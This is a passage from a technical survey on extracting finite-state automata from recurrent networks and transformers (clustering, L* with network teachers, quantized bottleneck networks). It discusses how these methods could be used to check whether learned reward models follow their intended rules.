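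Researchers also tried clustering on systems with continuous measurements, which are closer to a reward model's inputs. *State automata extraction from recurrent neural nets using k-means and fuzzy clustering* (Cechin, Simon and Stertz, 2003) trained a network on the motion of an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on its lower end. It compared k-means with fuzzy clustering, which lets a vector belong partly to several clusters. A related work in Portuguese, *Extração de conhecimento a partir de redes reurais recorrentes*, applied the same two algorithms to two physical systems. It also expressed the results as Markov chains, whose arrows carry probabilities, which is useful when the same symbol leads from one cluster to several others.

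### Four clusters for the Key task

A constructed example shows how clustering would work on the Key model. Suppose that the hidden state has two coordinates between −1 and 1, one for the side where the episode started and one for the key, as Early and colleagues' plot suggests. The first is about −0.8 if the episode started on the left and 0.8 if it started on the right. The second is about −0.3 before the agent visits the key zone and 0.3 afterwards. All four combinations are equally common. With k = 4, k-means can find these four clusters, and the recorded trajectories give the following transitions and rewards:

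| Cluster | on k | on t | on o |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL (no key, left start) | KL / 0 | NL / 0 | NL / 0 |
| NR (no key, right start) | KR / 0 | NR / 0 | NR / 0 |
| KL (key, left start) | KL / 0 | KL / 1 | KL / 0 |
| KR (key, right start) | KR / 0 | KR / 1 | KR / 0 |

An episode begins in NL or NR, depending on the agent's position. Minimization first groups the clusters by reward, which gives {NL, NR} and {KL, KR}. The symbol k leads from both NL and NR into the second group, and every other symbol leaves the current cluster unchanged. Neither group splits, so two states remain, N and K, and both starting clusters belong to N. The result would be the same if the first coordinate followed the agent's current side instead, so that o sometimes led from NL to NR, because minimization would still merge the two.

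Now suppose that k = 2, the correct number of states. K-means minimizes the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres. Splitting by side leaves each vector at a squared distance of about 0.09 from its centre, while splitting by key leaves 0.64. The best solution therefore has a left cluster and a right cluster, each containing histories with and without the key, so the recorded rewards for t in each cluster are a mixture of 0 and 1. If most visits to the treasure come after the key, a majority vote gives t/1 in both clusters, and minimization merges them into one state that rewards every step in the treasure zone. A faithful extraction from a network that ignores the key would give the same machine, so we cannot tell from the machine alone whether the fault lies in the network or in the choice of k.

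With k = 3 the mistake is harder to see. The best solution separates NL from KL but merges the two clusters on the right into one, R (or does the same with left and right swapped). By majority vote, R gives t/1, k/0 and o/0 and always leads back to itself, like KL. Minimization therefore merges R with KL, and the resulting table is identical to that of the correct two-state machine. The only difference is that episodes beginning on the right start in K, so they earn the treasure reward without a key.

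A grid can fail on the same data, and a finer grid is not always better. With q = 2, the boundaries are at 0 and each of the four clumps falls into its own box. With q = 3, the boundaries are at −0.33 and 0.33, so −0.3 and 0.3 fall into the same interval and the machine no longer represents the key. With q = 4, the machine represents the key again.

Anyone can check for mixed rewards like those in these examples without knowing the intended rule. When vectors in one cluster earn clearly different rewards on the same symbol, the cluster covers more than one state, or the alphabet leaves out something relevant. In the Timer task, however, a cluster that covers the first 50 clock values has no mixed rewards, because all 50 values earn the same reward. On o, 49 of the 50 lead back to the same cluster, so a table based on majority votes would agree with 98% of these transitions but describe a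 clock that never reaches the change in reward.

### Kolen's objection

Zeng and colleagues found that, in 14 of the 15 networks they examined, the clusters from their method stayed distinct on strings of about the training length but merged on much longer ones. To prevent this, they rounded every hidden number to 0.2 or 0.8 before passing it to the next step, throughout training. A network trained this way on the language of strings without 000 used only six distinct hidden vectors, which reduced to the correct four states, and its states could not drift. Training took about 30% longer. Rounding the hidden state of an already trained network lowered its accuracy on its own training strings from 100% to 85%. Das and Mozer instead built a clustering step into training, assuming that the network's hidden vector is a noisy copy of a true discrete state.

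Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* that clustering has a more fundamental problem. Whether two histories are equivalent depends on everything that may follow, but clustering groups hidden vectors that are close together now, and in a recurrent network they may not stay close.

His main example is a small network with three hidden numbers that runs without any input and outputs A or B according to the sign of the first number. He started it from a thousand points within 0.01 of each other. By the seventh step, some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole range of the network's behaviour. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions. However small the regions are, vectors from the same region eventually move apart. The extracted machine then seems to move between states at random, although the network is deterministic.

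In another of his examples, each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. This doubles the distance between nearby numbers, so a region 1/1,024 wide covers the entire interval after ten steps. Predicting the outputs over a 100-step episode would require regions about 2^100 times smaller than the interval, and therefore more than 10^30 states.

Kolen also argues that the complexity of a system's description depends partly on the observer's choices. In one example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's of almost equal length. Across wheels of all speeds, the set of such records is a language that no finite automaton can recognise, since a machine would have to count the r's to check the l's. If the observer divides the circle into three zones instead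 of two, the same wheels produce a more complex language. Likewise, whoever chooses the alphabet, the rounding of rewards and the partition for a reward model partly determines how complex its description will be.

Kolen concedes that a network's true dynamics may not matter if training it is only a way to design a finite-state machine and the engineer will discard the network afterwards. The success of Omlin and Giles fits this case. Checking a reward model is different because the network will still be used to train agents, and a machine that describes it wrongly is worse than none.

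### Casey's reply and its reach

*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) gives the strongest theoretical case for extraction. It proves that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the minimal machine for that computation. A network that recognises a language correctly therefore has regions corresponding to those states, which extraction can try to find.

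A corollary is that a network that computes reliably despite noise in its hidden state can perform only finite-state computations. Casey's original proof of this corollary contained an error, which he corrected in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved a similar result for a broad class of systems and showed that arbitrarily small noise is enough. Informally, if noise can turn one hidden vector into another, a network that computes reliably must treat both alike, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many groups of vectors that the network can reliably tell apart.

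This answers Kolen for networks that meet the condition. His chaotic network does not, since a slight disturbance changes its later outputs. Several findings suggest that many trained networks do not meet it either. Zeng and colleagues' networks lost their states on long strings, and Early and colleagues' Key network drifted from one state to another while the agent stayed still. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes how recurrent networks can also learn some languages that no finite automaton can recognise, so even a successful network need not be equivalent to a finite-state machine.

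The theorems also leave the number of states open. If a network with four hidden values, each ranging from −1 to 1, could reliably distinguish differences of 0.01, it could have up to 200^4 = 1.6 billion states. When episodes have a fixed length, such as 100 steps over three symbols, any rule can be written as a finite machine, because the machine can have a separate state for every history. A reader needs a small machine, and Casey's result guarantees one only if the network has learned the intended rule, or another simple rule, and follows it reliably.

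One could check the condition directly on a particular reward model by slightly disturbing the hidden state mid-episode, continuing the episode with the same inputs, and comparing the later rewards with those from the undisturbed run. If the rewards hardly change, the regions are stable and a partition makes sense, but if they diverge, no partition into a modest number of regions will match the network's behavior for long.

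### Comparing clusters with the true states

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested on a larger scale whether the hidden vectors of trained networks correspond to the states of the true machine. They generated about 500 random languages, trained a network on each, and looked for a decoder, a function that maps hidden vectors to states of the minimal DFA. Simple linear decoders did as well as complex ones, but neither was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the DFAs grew.

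The decoders improved when Michalenko and colleagues merged some of the DFA's states into "superstates". At each round, they greedily merged the two states whose merger raised decoding accuracy most. Merging always makes decoding easier because there are fewer answers to choose from, so they compared their mergers with random ones, and theirs did better. In one language with a six-state DFA, two of the states described the same repeating pattern at different places in the string, and the hidden vectors for these two states lay close together.

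If N and K formed a superstate in a Key model, the model would have lost the distinction that the task depends on. Decoding accuracy alone cannot show whether this has happened. A network that always gives the right reward must keep the two histories apart somewhere in its hidden state, because identical hidden vectors produce identical rewards when the later inputs are the same. The difference may be too small for the decoder to detect but large enough to change the reward later.

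The evidence is more favourable for networks that have learned their languages almost perfectly. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 59 languages whose machines had up to 12 states, until the networks made no validation errors for three rounds in a row. A linear classifier given the true states as labels perfectly separated the hidden vectors in 1,235 (91%) of the 1,350 networks that classified at least 80% of new strings correctly.

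Clustering doesn't have these labels. To score it, Muškardin and colleagues measured the ambiguity of each cluster, which is 0 if all its vectors belong to one true state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. For a cluster in which a share p_q of the vectors belongs to state q, out of |Q| states, it is

amb = −Σ_q p_q log_{|Q|} p_q

In the Key example with k = 2, half of each cluster has the key and half does not, so the ambiguity is 1. If three quarters had the key, it would still be 0.81. The table shows how often k-means reached an ambiguity of 0 in every cluster, where n is the number of states in the true minimal machine:

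| Number of clusters | Networks with perfect clusters (of 1,350) |
|---|---|
| k = n | 49 |
| k = 2n | 209 |
| k = 4n | 432 |
| k = 6n | 629 |
| k = 8n | 783 |

Setting the number of clusters k to the correct number of states n worked in fewer than 4% of the networks, while k = 8n worked in 58%. One reason may be that networks store more than the current state. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand. These networks need a separate cluster for every pair of state and symbol, which would be six for the Key task. The machines they extracted from perfect clusterings were too large, but minimization reduced them to the true ones. At k = 8n, ambiguity averaged 0.018 but was 0.67 in the worst network, and they advise against relying on clusters alone where safety is at stake.

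Low ambiguity can also be meaningless when the clusters are very small. Mean shift, which finds dense areas and determines the number of clusters automatically, produced perfect clusters in 1,331 networks at its finest setting. But it used an average of 391 clusters for only about 2,500 vectors, and a cluster with only a few vectors is almost certain to be pure.

For a reward model, calculating the ambiguity requires the true rule, and the number of states, n, is unknown too. The Timer task needs 51 states, so k = 8n would mean 408 clusters. Early and colleagues' 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps would supply about 1,200 vectors per cluster on average, which is enough for common transitions but perhaps not for the rare ones, where errors are likely to go unnoticed. The networks in Muškardin and colleagues' study read only a few discrete symbols. A network that reads exact positions will produce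 more widely scattered vectors, and how much this harms the clusters is an open question.

State merging avoids choosing k or q. It starts with a separate state for every sequence in a sample, arranged as a tree, so that o, o k and o k t are three states in a row. It then merges states that appear to be the same until no more merges are justified. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), Merrill and Tsilivis used the hidden vectors to guide the merges and extracted faithful automata from networks trained on all seven Tomita languages. Someone still has to choose how similar two vectors must be for their states to merge, and that choice affects the resolution.

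Merrill and Tsilivis also found that extraction needed fewer sample strings if they kept training a network after it had learned its language perfectly. They suggest that the extra training pulls the vectors for each state towards a single point. If the same held for reward models, training past the point where the return error stops falling might make a machine easier to extract without changing the model's accuracy. However, their languages need only a handful of states, and they leave larger machines and alphabets to future work.

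## Querying the network with the L* algorithm

With grids, clustering and state merging, someone has to choose a resolution by setting the number of intervals, the number of clusters or a similarity threshold. L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, avoids this choice. It learns a DFA by asking a "teacher" about particular sequences, and it adds a state only when the answers prove that two histories behave differently.

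The teacher must answer two kinds of question about a set of words, where a word is any finite sequence of symbols. In a membership query, L* asks whether one word belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, L* presents a complete DFA, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a word that the DFA misclassifies. If some DFA recognises the set, L* always finds the smallest one. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

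This is possible because L* chooses its own queries. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) notes that finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed sample of accepted and rejected words is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large sample.

### The observation table

L* records the teacher's answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix (the beginning of a word) and each column to a suffix (an ending). The entry for prefix u and suffix v is 1 if the teacher accepts the word uv and 0 if not. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix distinguishes them, so they cannot share a state. If their rows are the same, L* treats them as one state until a counterexample shows otherwise. This is the Myhill–Nerode test applied to a short list of suffixes instead of all possible ones.

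Some prefixes in the table stand for states. The table also has a row for each of these prefixes extended by each symbol, which shows where the transition on that symbol leads. The table is closed if the row of every extension matches the row of a prefix that stands for a state. If an extension's row matches none of these, L* makes the extension a state, adds its own extensions and fills in the missing entries with membership queries.

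Once the table is closed, L* builds a hypothesis automaton from it. The start state is the row of the empty word. On a symbol σ, the automaton moves from the state of u to the state whose row matches that of uσ. A state is accepting if its entry under the empty suffix is 1.

To use this on the Key task, we need a yes-or-no question about each word. Let the teacher accept a word if its last step earns a reward, so that it accepts k o t and rejects k t o. It rejects the empty word, which has no last step. L* begins with the empty word as its only prefix and its only suffix, which gives the first column of this table:

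| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix t (added later) |
|---|---|---|
| empty (start state) | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0 | 1 |
| t | 0 | 0 |
| o | 0 | 0 |

With only the first column, all the rows are the same, so the table is closed. The hypothesis has one state and rejects every word, which is equivalent to never giving a reward. A teacher that knows the rule returns the word k t as a counterexample.

L* then uses the counterexample to find a suffix missing from its table. The hypothesis puts k in the same state as the empty word, so replacing k with the empty word should not change the teacher's answer. But the teacher accepts k t and rejects t. The suffix t therefore separates k from the empty word, and L* adds it as a column. For longer counterexamples, L* replaces longer and longer prefixes in this way until the answer changes.

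In the second column, the row of k becomes 0 1, which matches no state, so k becomes a state and L* adds the extensions k k, k t and k o. The row of k t is 1 1, which is also new, so k t becomes a state too. Its extensions bring in nothing further, and the table is closed:

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix t | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | N |
| k | 0 | 1 | K |
| k t | 1 | 1 | P |
| t | 0 | 0 | N |
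| o | 0 | 0 | N |
| k k | 0 | 1 | K |
| k o | 0 | 1 | K |
| k t k | 0 | 1 | K |
| k t t | 1 | 1 | P |
| k t o | 0 | 1 | K |

This is the Key task's three-state Moore machine, with the same states N, K and P as before. L* found it without being given the number of states, using 17 distinct membership queries and two hypotheses, the first rejected and the second accepted.

Angluin's original version adds the counterexample and its prefixes as rows instead. The table must then meet a second condition, consistency, which means that two prefixes with the same row still have the same row when any symbol is appended to both. Here the empty word and k would both have the row 0, but appending t to each would give 0 and 1. L* fixes this by adding the suffix t, and arrives at the same table.

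### A network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav use a trained recurrent network as the teacher in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Membership queries are easy because the network can process the word. Equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many words to check. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud note in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that the problem is undecidable in general.

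Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the hypothesis with a second rough machine, which they get by dividing the network's hidden space into regions as Omlin and Giles did. But they start with very few regions and add more only when the comparison requires it. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Treat the whole hidden space as one region. Pair it with the start state of the hypothesis.
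2. Feed each symbol to the network and to the hypothesis, and note the region and the state that they reach. Continue from the first hidden vector to reach each region, and go no further from later ones.
3. At every hidden vector, compare the network's answer on the word so far with that of the hypothesis. If they differ, return the word as a counterexample.
4. If a region already paired with one state of the hypothesis turns up with another, two words w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different states. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so some suffix s separates the two states. Run the network on w₁s and w₂s.
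5. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either word, return that word as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region is too coarse, so split it and start the comparison again.
6. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Several regions may share one state, since the rough machine need not be minimal. To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side, to separate the new hidden vector from the earlier ones. Each such split adds exactly one region, however long the hidden vector is.

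The Key task shows why this needs safeguards. With one region and the one-state hypothesis, the symbols k, t and o all lead back to the same region and the same state. The network and the hypothesis both reject all three one-symbol words. Nothing remains to explore, so the method would accept a machine that never gives a reward, without having checked any word longer than one symbol.

Weiss and colleagues therefore give the teacher two words at the start, one that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and test every hypothesis on both. They also make the first split much more aggressive, dividing the space along the dimensions where the conflicting vectors differ most. They usually use ten dimensions, which can create about a thousand regions.

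Given the accepted word k t, L* soon proposes the correct three-state machine. On the symbol k, the network stays in its single region, but the hypothesis moves from N to K. The suffix t separates these two states. The network rejects t and accepts k t, as the hypothesis predicts, so the region wrongly combines N and K, and the method splits it.

The outcome can differ for a network like the Key model of Early and colleagues, whose hidden state drifted while the agent waited in the treasure zone without the key. Suppose the hidden vector reaches a region already paired with K after eight t's, while the hypothesis is still in N. The network then rewards a ninth t and the hypothesis does not, so the string of nine t's is a counterexample, and L* adds states to represent the drift. This happens only if the regions are fine enough to follow the drift. If the first t leaves the hidden vector in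 the starting region, the exploration goes no further along that path and misses the fault, as a coarse grid would.

### Real counterexamples, uncertain agreement

Every counterexample from this method is real, because the network has processed that exact word and its answer contradicted the hypothesis. Every state in the final machine therefore reflects some difference in the network's answers. Extraction with a grid or clustering lacks this guarantee, because a badly placed boundary can create states that minimization fails to remove.

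Acceptance is a weaker result because it means only that the hypothesis agrees with a rough partition of the hidden space. Weiss and colleagues say this does not prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the network. In one of their experiments, the method accepted a two-state machine for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. Agreement averaged about 93% across the three networks in that group, so if the other two machines were nearly perfect, this one agreed with its network on only about 79% of strings.

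A more troubling case came from an LSTM trained on strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. The network classified all its 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct machine for the intended language. The search continued, and 85 seconds later it found that the network also accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Stopping the extraction after a minute would have produced a machine that matched the intended language, even though the network had not learned it.

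This is a problem for checking a reward model, because the intended machine is usually small and L* proposes small machines first. If the Key model behaves correctly on short words, L* will propose the three-state machine early, even if the model fails on longer ones. Only the time spent searching after that makes the result meaningful evidence that the model is correct.

### Results on language recognizers

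Weiss and colleagues first tried the method on networks with two layers of 100 GRU units, trained on the seven Tomita grammars. It recovered the correct machine for each grammar in under two seconds.

They then generated 54 random DFAs with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols, trained a GRU or LSTM network on each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 cases, extraction produced a machine for exactly the intended language. Most of the others ran out of time. Their last hypotheses usually agreed with the networks on well over 99% of random strings, but some were far too large, with 155 states for a ten-state language and 150 for a five-state language.

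For comparison, they divided each dimension of the hidden space into two intervals, as Omlin and Giles had done. Even with 1,000 seconds per network, this never produced a complete machine. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states, and almost no string of length 1,000 stayed within the explored part. On the strings that did, the machine was often more than 99% accurate. But dividing the space this way gave even the smallest network 2^50 boxes, so each hidden vector may have had its own.

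Balanced parentheses are a harder test. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to accept strings of letters and parentheses in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. No DFA can recognise this language, because parentheses can be nested to any depth, so the method can only find DFAs that are correct up to some depth.

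In 400 seconds, L* reached depth 8 for both networks, and nearly every counterexample deepened the machine by one level. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead, L* reached depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. The random search took 33 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU and never found a third. K-means with up to 100 clusters gave machines that roughly handled depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

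Near the end, the method also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. Other networks with perfect test scores had more obvious faults, and Weiss and colleagues ran each extraction below for up to 400 seconds:

| Network and intended language | Accuracy on training and test strings | A word wrongly accepted | Size of the last machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, simple email addresses | 100% | 25.net | 134 states |
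| LSTM, the digits 1 to 5 in order | 100% | aca11 | 118 states |
| GRU, simple lists in the JSON data format | 100% | [S, | 441 states |

The email network had 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Half of them were valid addresses, and the rest were made by applying a few random changes to valid ones. The network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and the method found this 1.6 seconds after L* proposed the relevant hypothesis. Random search found nothing in 400 seconds beyond the example it began with, and k-means returned a machine that rejected everything.

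The method found errors in the email network quickly, but the 134-state machine was nearly useless as a description of the network, with almost random accuracy on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could describe what this network had learned. The results also show that low error on held-out trajectories is weak evidence that a reward model follows the intended rule, particularly when the same process produced the training and test trajectories.

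### Other ways to search for counterexamples

Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep the general scheme but replace the SVM with something cheaper. To separate two conflicting hidden vectors h₁ and h₂, they use the flat boundary halfway between them, which contains every point x that satisfies

(h₂ − h₁) · x = (h₂ − h₁) · (h₁ + h₂)/2

They trained small LSTMs and GRUs on 27 languages and allowed ten seconds per extraction. The extracted machine agreed with the network on every test string for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. On the fifth Tomita grammar, the LSTM had 83% accuracy, and the machine reproduced its errors exactly. This result is the reverse of Omlin and Giles's and is more useful for checking a reward model.

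Both methods need access to the hidden vectors. If only the outputs are available, the teacher can test random words, as Mayr and Yovine did for neural networks in 2018. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the number of random samples for the i-th equivalence query as

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With this many samples at each query, the probability that the algorithm ever accepts a machine that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the sampled distribution is at most δ. The first query needs 74 samples when ε = δ = 0.05 and about 1,200 when ε = δ = 0.005.

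The guarantee depends on the distribution from which the words are sampled. For the Key model that drifts, a random word over three symbols starts with nine t's only about once in 20,000, so even 1,200 samples would probably miss the fault. The guarantee would still hold, because such errors affect far less than 0.5% of words. But an agent trained on the reward does not choose words at random, and it could learn to wait in the treasure zone.

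Two further approaches use the hypothesis to direct the search. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, generate test words from the hypothesis, which software engineers call conformance testing. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a property the network should have, such as "no reward before the key", and uses L* to look for violations. In its experiments, this found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling did. If the hypothesis violates the property along a loop, such as repeated t's, the loop also gives a family of candidate words to run through the network.

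### Finite alphabets and continuous observations

L* needs a finite alphabet because it extends every state by every symbol. The language recognizers above read symbols directly, but for the Key model someone has to choose a finite set of positions to serve as symbols, such as the points of a grid.

If each symbol is represented by one fixed point, the answers are consistent, and every counterexample is real for those points. But the extraction doesn't test the rest of each zone, so it would miss a fault at a zone's edge. If the points vary or come from recorded trajectories, two trajectories with the same word may get different rewards, and L* cannot handle a teacher that gives different answers to the same query.

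A second difficulty is that L* generates its own words, and many of them describe impossible movements, such as going from the key zone to the treasure zone in a step or two. Nine of the 17 words in the Key example describe such movements, including k t, k o t and k t t. The training labels do not constrain the network's rewards for these words, yet the states K and P depend on those rewards. Starting from the counterexample k o o o t, which is physically possible, would not help, since L* would still extend k by t to determine where that transition leads.

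Answering 0 for every impossible word without running the network can hide the network's errors, as da Silva and Yovine show. They study languages with nested brackets, using machines that read each string as a tree. An earlier method for this, VPL*, rejects every badly formed input automatically. Applied in this way to a transformer trained on balanced brackets, it returned the correct two-rule grammar. When da Silva and Yovine also ran the transformer on the badly formed inputs, it accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 that the learner tried. On 15 test languages whose teachers were correct by construction, the same procedure made 24,228 such queries, and the teachers accepted none.

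For a reward model, filtering out a word is more defensible when the physics of the environment makes the word impossible, because no agent can then earn a reward by producing it. It isn't defensible to filter out words that are merely unusual or improper, like long visits to the treasure without the key. Filtering also leaves the transitions on impossible words without evidence, so readers need to know which transitions those are.

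*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) avoids both problems by not using queries. Slimi and colleagues record the network's inputs, hidden vectors and outputs, and adapt Merrill and Tsilivis's state merging to real-valued inputs. Each transition is labelled with a range of numbers instead of a symbol. Someone still has to divide the inputs into classes beforehand, but the method includes a test for whether the division is too coarse, which it is if two recorded sequences go through the same classes and end with different outputs.

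They tested it on versions of the Tomita grammars in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and numbers from −10 up to 0 replace the other. The extracted machines matched the networks perfectly on all seven grammars and had the same number of states as for the ordinary versions. This result is encouraging, but the task is easy because only the sign of each number matters. The Key model's rewards depend on where the position lies relative to the edges of two zones, and its hidden state also records the side where the episode started, so the machine would have to represent many more distinctions.

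### Outputs beyond yes and no

L* learns DFAs, which can only accept or reject an input sequence. For the Key task, asking whether the predicted reward is above 0.5 is enough. In the Timer task, a step can earn −1, 0 or +1, and one yes-or-no question cannot separate three values.

Adriaensen and Maene use a version of L* for Moore machines, in which each entry of the observation table can be any label from a finite set. Closedness and counterexamples work as before. Applying L* to a network's continuous rewards still requires either rounding them to a finite set of values first or using a version of the algorithm that handles real numbers.

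They also apply the method to transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state, by dividing the space of activations just before the final output layer into regions. A transformer cannot compute the next activation vector from the current one and a single new symbol, so they rerun it on the whole extended word each time. The same procedure would work for the transformer reward model of Kim and colleagues, although nobody appears to have tried it.

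Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers on seven languages, with three networks for each, to predict the correct machine's state after every symbol. L* recovered the exact machine from all three networks for five of the languages and from two of three for the other two, one of which was Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. The Parity networks were trained on strings of 32 symbols. On strings of 100 symbols, they predicted the last ten states with 46% accuracy, no better than guessing, and made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Even so, L* returned the correct machine from two of them in under a quarter of a second. The machine had a perfect task match but almost no fidelity on long strings, because the search for counterexamples ended before the strings were long enough for the networks to fail.

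In another experiment, they trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings made up entirely of 1s, the training data contained no 0s, so the networks never learned to reject a string after a 0. On mixed test strings, their accuracy over the last ten positions was 0%. The extracted machines matched the networks completely and lacked the rejecting state, which made the fault easy to see. A reward model would have the same gap if no training trajectory visited the treasure without the key. If the queries included such a visit, the extracted machine would then have no state N.

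### Noise and time-outs

L* treats every answer as exact, so a single wrong answer changes the machine. If the Key model is right on every word except k o t, to which it gives no reward, the smallest Moore machine that reproduces its answers grows from three states to six. It needs a new start state, a state for "k was the first symbol" and a state for "the word so far is k o" to tell k o t apart from all other words. One exception on a word of n symbols adds up to n + 1 states, because the word and each of its shorter beginnings, including the empty one, can need a new state. A few isolated errors on words of 50 steps could turn a readable machine into one with well over a hundred states, even though the network's average error hardly changes.

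Rounding removes some of this noise. The CSC model's typical reward error on the Key task is about 0.03, so predictions will rarely cross a threshold of 0.5 by accident. Rounding works much less well on the Charger task, because neighbouring charge levels differ by less than the model's typical error. Rounding finely enough to separate them would give some words the wrong label, and L* would add states to fit each wrong label.

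An accurate network can also require a large machine, though for a different reason. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained an LSTM on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. The smallest correct DFA for this language has 32 states, one for every combination of the last five symbols. The LSTM was 99% accurate, but at the ten-second limit L* had a 28-state machine that agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings. A time-out can therefore mean either that the network has learned the wrong rule or that the right rule needs many states.

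The Timer task needs many states and long words. If we ask only whether the last step earns +1, the shortest accepted word is 50 o's followed by a t. An exploration that divides the early part of the episode into too few regions will not reach this word, but somebody who knows the rule can supply it. L* can then use it as a counterexample 50 times in a row, because each round adds a column that separates one more clock value, and it ends with a 52-state Moore machine. The complete table has about 8,000 entries, which a small network can fill quickly, so the extraction would take little compute if the network had learned the clock perfectly. The hard parts are knowing that such a long word matters and getting a correct answer for every entry.

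Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with a related algorithm called KV, which needs as many rounds as the machine has states. L* usually needs fewer rounds and depends less on the search for counterexamples. KV's small steps make it easier to stop early when a network's behaviour does not fit any finite machine.

An extraction that times out still yields a list of counterexamples, which are short words on which the network contradicts a simple hypothesis. For the email network, this list was much more useful than the extracted machine. For a reward model, a person could decide for each counterexample whether the network or the hypothesis gave the right reward, but only if the word represents a trajectory an agent could follow.

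## Quantized bottleneck networks and the Atari policies

L* learns from a trained network's outputs without changing the network. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) instead insert small components that restrict the network's memory to a finite set of values. They check that the network still behaves as before, then read a finite-state machine off the altered network. Their networks are policies, which choose an agent's actions, and some of them play Atari games from the screen. The method needs several changes to suit a reward model, which outputs a number rather than choosing from a short list of actions.

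### Three-valued codes

At each step, such a policy turns its observation, for example a video frame, into a vector of features, f_t. A recurrent layer combines the features with the hidden state to produce the next hidden state, h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, f_t), from which a final layer picks an action. The features and hidden state are continuous, so a finite machine needs a discrete version of each.

Koul and colleagues obtain these versions with a quantized bottleneck network (QBN). This is an autoencoder, a network with an encoder E that turns an input x into a code and a decoder D that tries to rebuild x from the code. In between, a QBN rounds each number in the code to −1, 0 or 1:

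b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

A code of B numbers, or units, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, can take up to 3^B values. Suppose the encoder gives a hidden vector the code (0.9, −0.2, −0.7). Rounding makes it (1, 0, −1), and the decoder returns a reconstruction of the original vector. Every hidden vector whose code rounds to (1, 0, −1) gets the same reconstruction, so the rest of the network cannot distinguish them. A QBN therefore divides the hidden space into regions, like Omlin and Giles's grid, but training determines where the boundaries lie.

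Before rounding, an activation function keeps each unit between −1 and 1. The usual choice, tanh, is steepest at 0, so units rarely settle there. Koul and colleagues use a function that is flat around 0:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

The activation function's slope at 0 is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. An input of 0.3 gives 0.08, compared with 0.29 for tanh. The output rounds to 0 for inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

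Rounding also interferes with training. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. But a slight change in a unit almost never changes its rounded value, so the calculated effect is zero and the encoder learns nothing. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem. It rounds as usual when computing the output, but treats rounding as if it left the value unchanged when computing the adjustments. For example, if a unit's value of 0.6 rounds to 1 and a smaller number would reduce the decoder's error, training lowers the 0.6, and the code changes to 0 once the value falls below 0.5. These adjustments are only approximate, but Koul and colleagues found that they work well for QBNs.

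### From network to table

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Train the recurrent policy in the ordinary way.
2. Run it in its environment and record its features and hidden vectors.
3. Train one QBN to reproduce the recorded features and another to reproduce the recorded hidden vectors.
4. Insert the feature QBN between the feature layers and the recurrent layer, and the hidden-state QBN into the loop that carries the hidden state to the next step.
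5. If the altered network performs worse than the original, fine-tune it, which means training it further on the recorded runs.
6. Run the altered network and record the old hidden code, the feature code, the new hidden code and the action at each step. Each distinct hidden code becomes a state, each distinct feature code becomes a symbol, and the records fill in a table of transitions.
7. Minimize the machine.

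A QBN trains quickly because it only has to reproduce single vectors, not learn how they change over time. Koul and colleagues also tried training networks that had discrete memory from the start, but could not get any to play the Atari games well.

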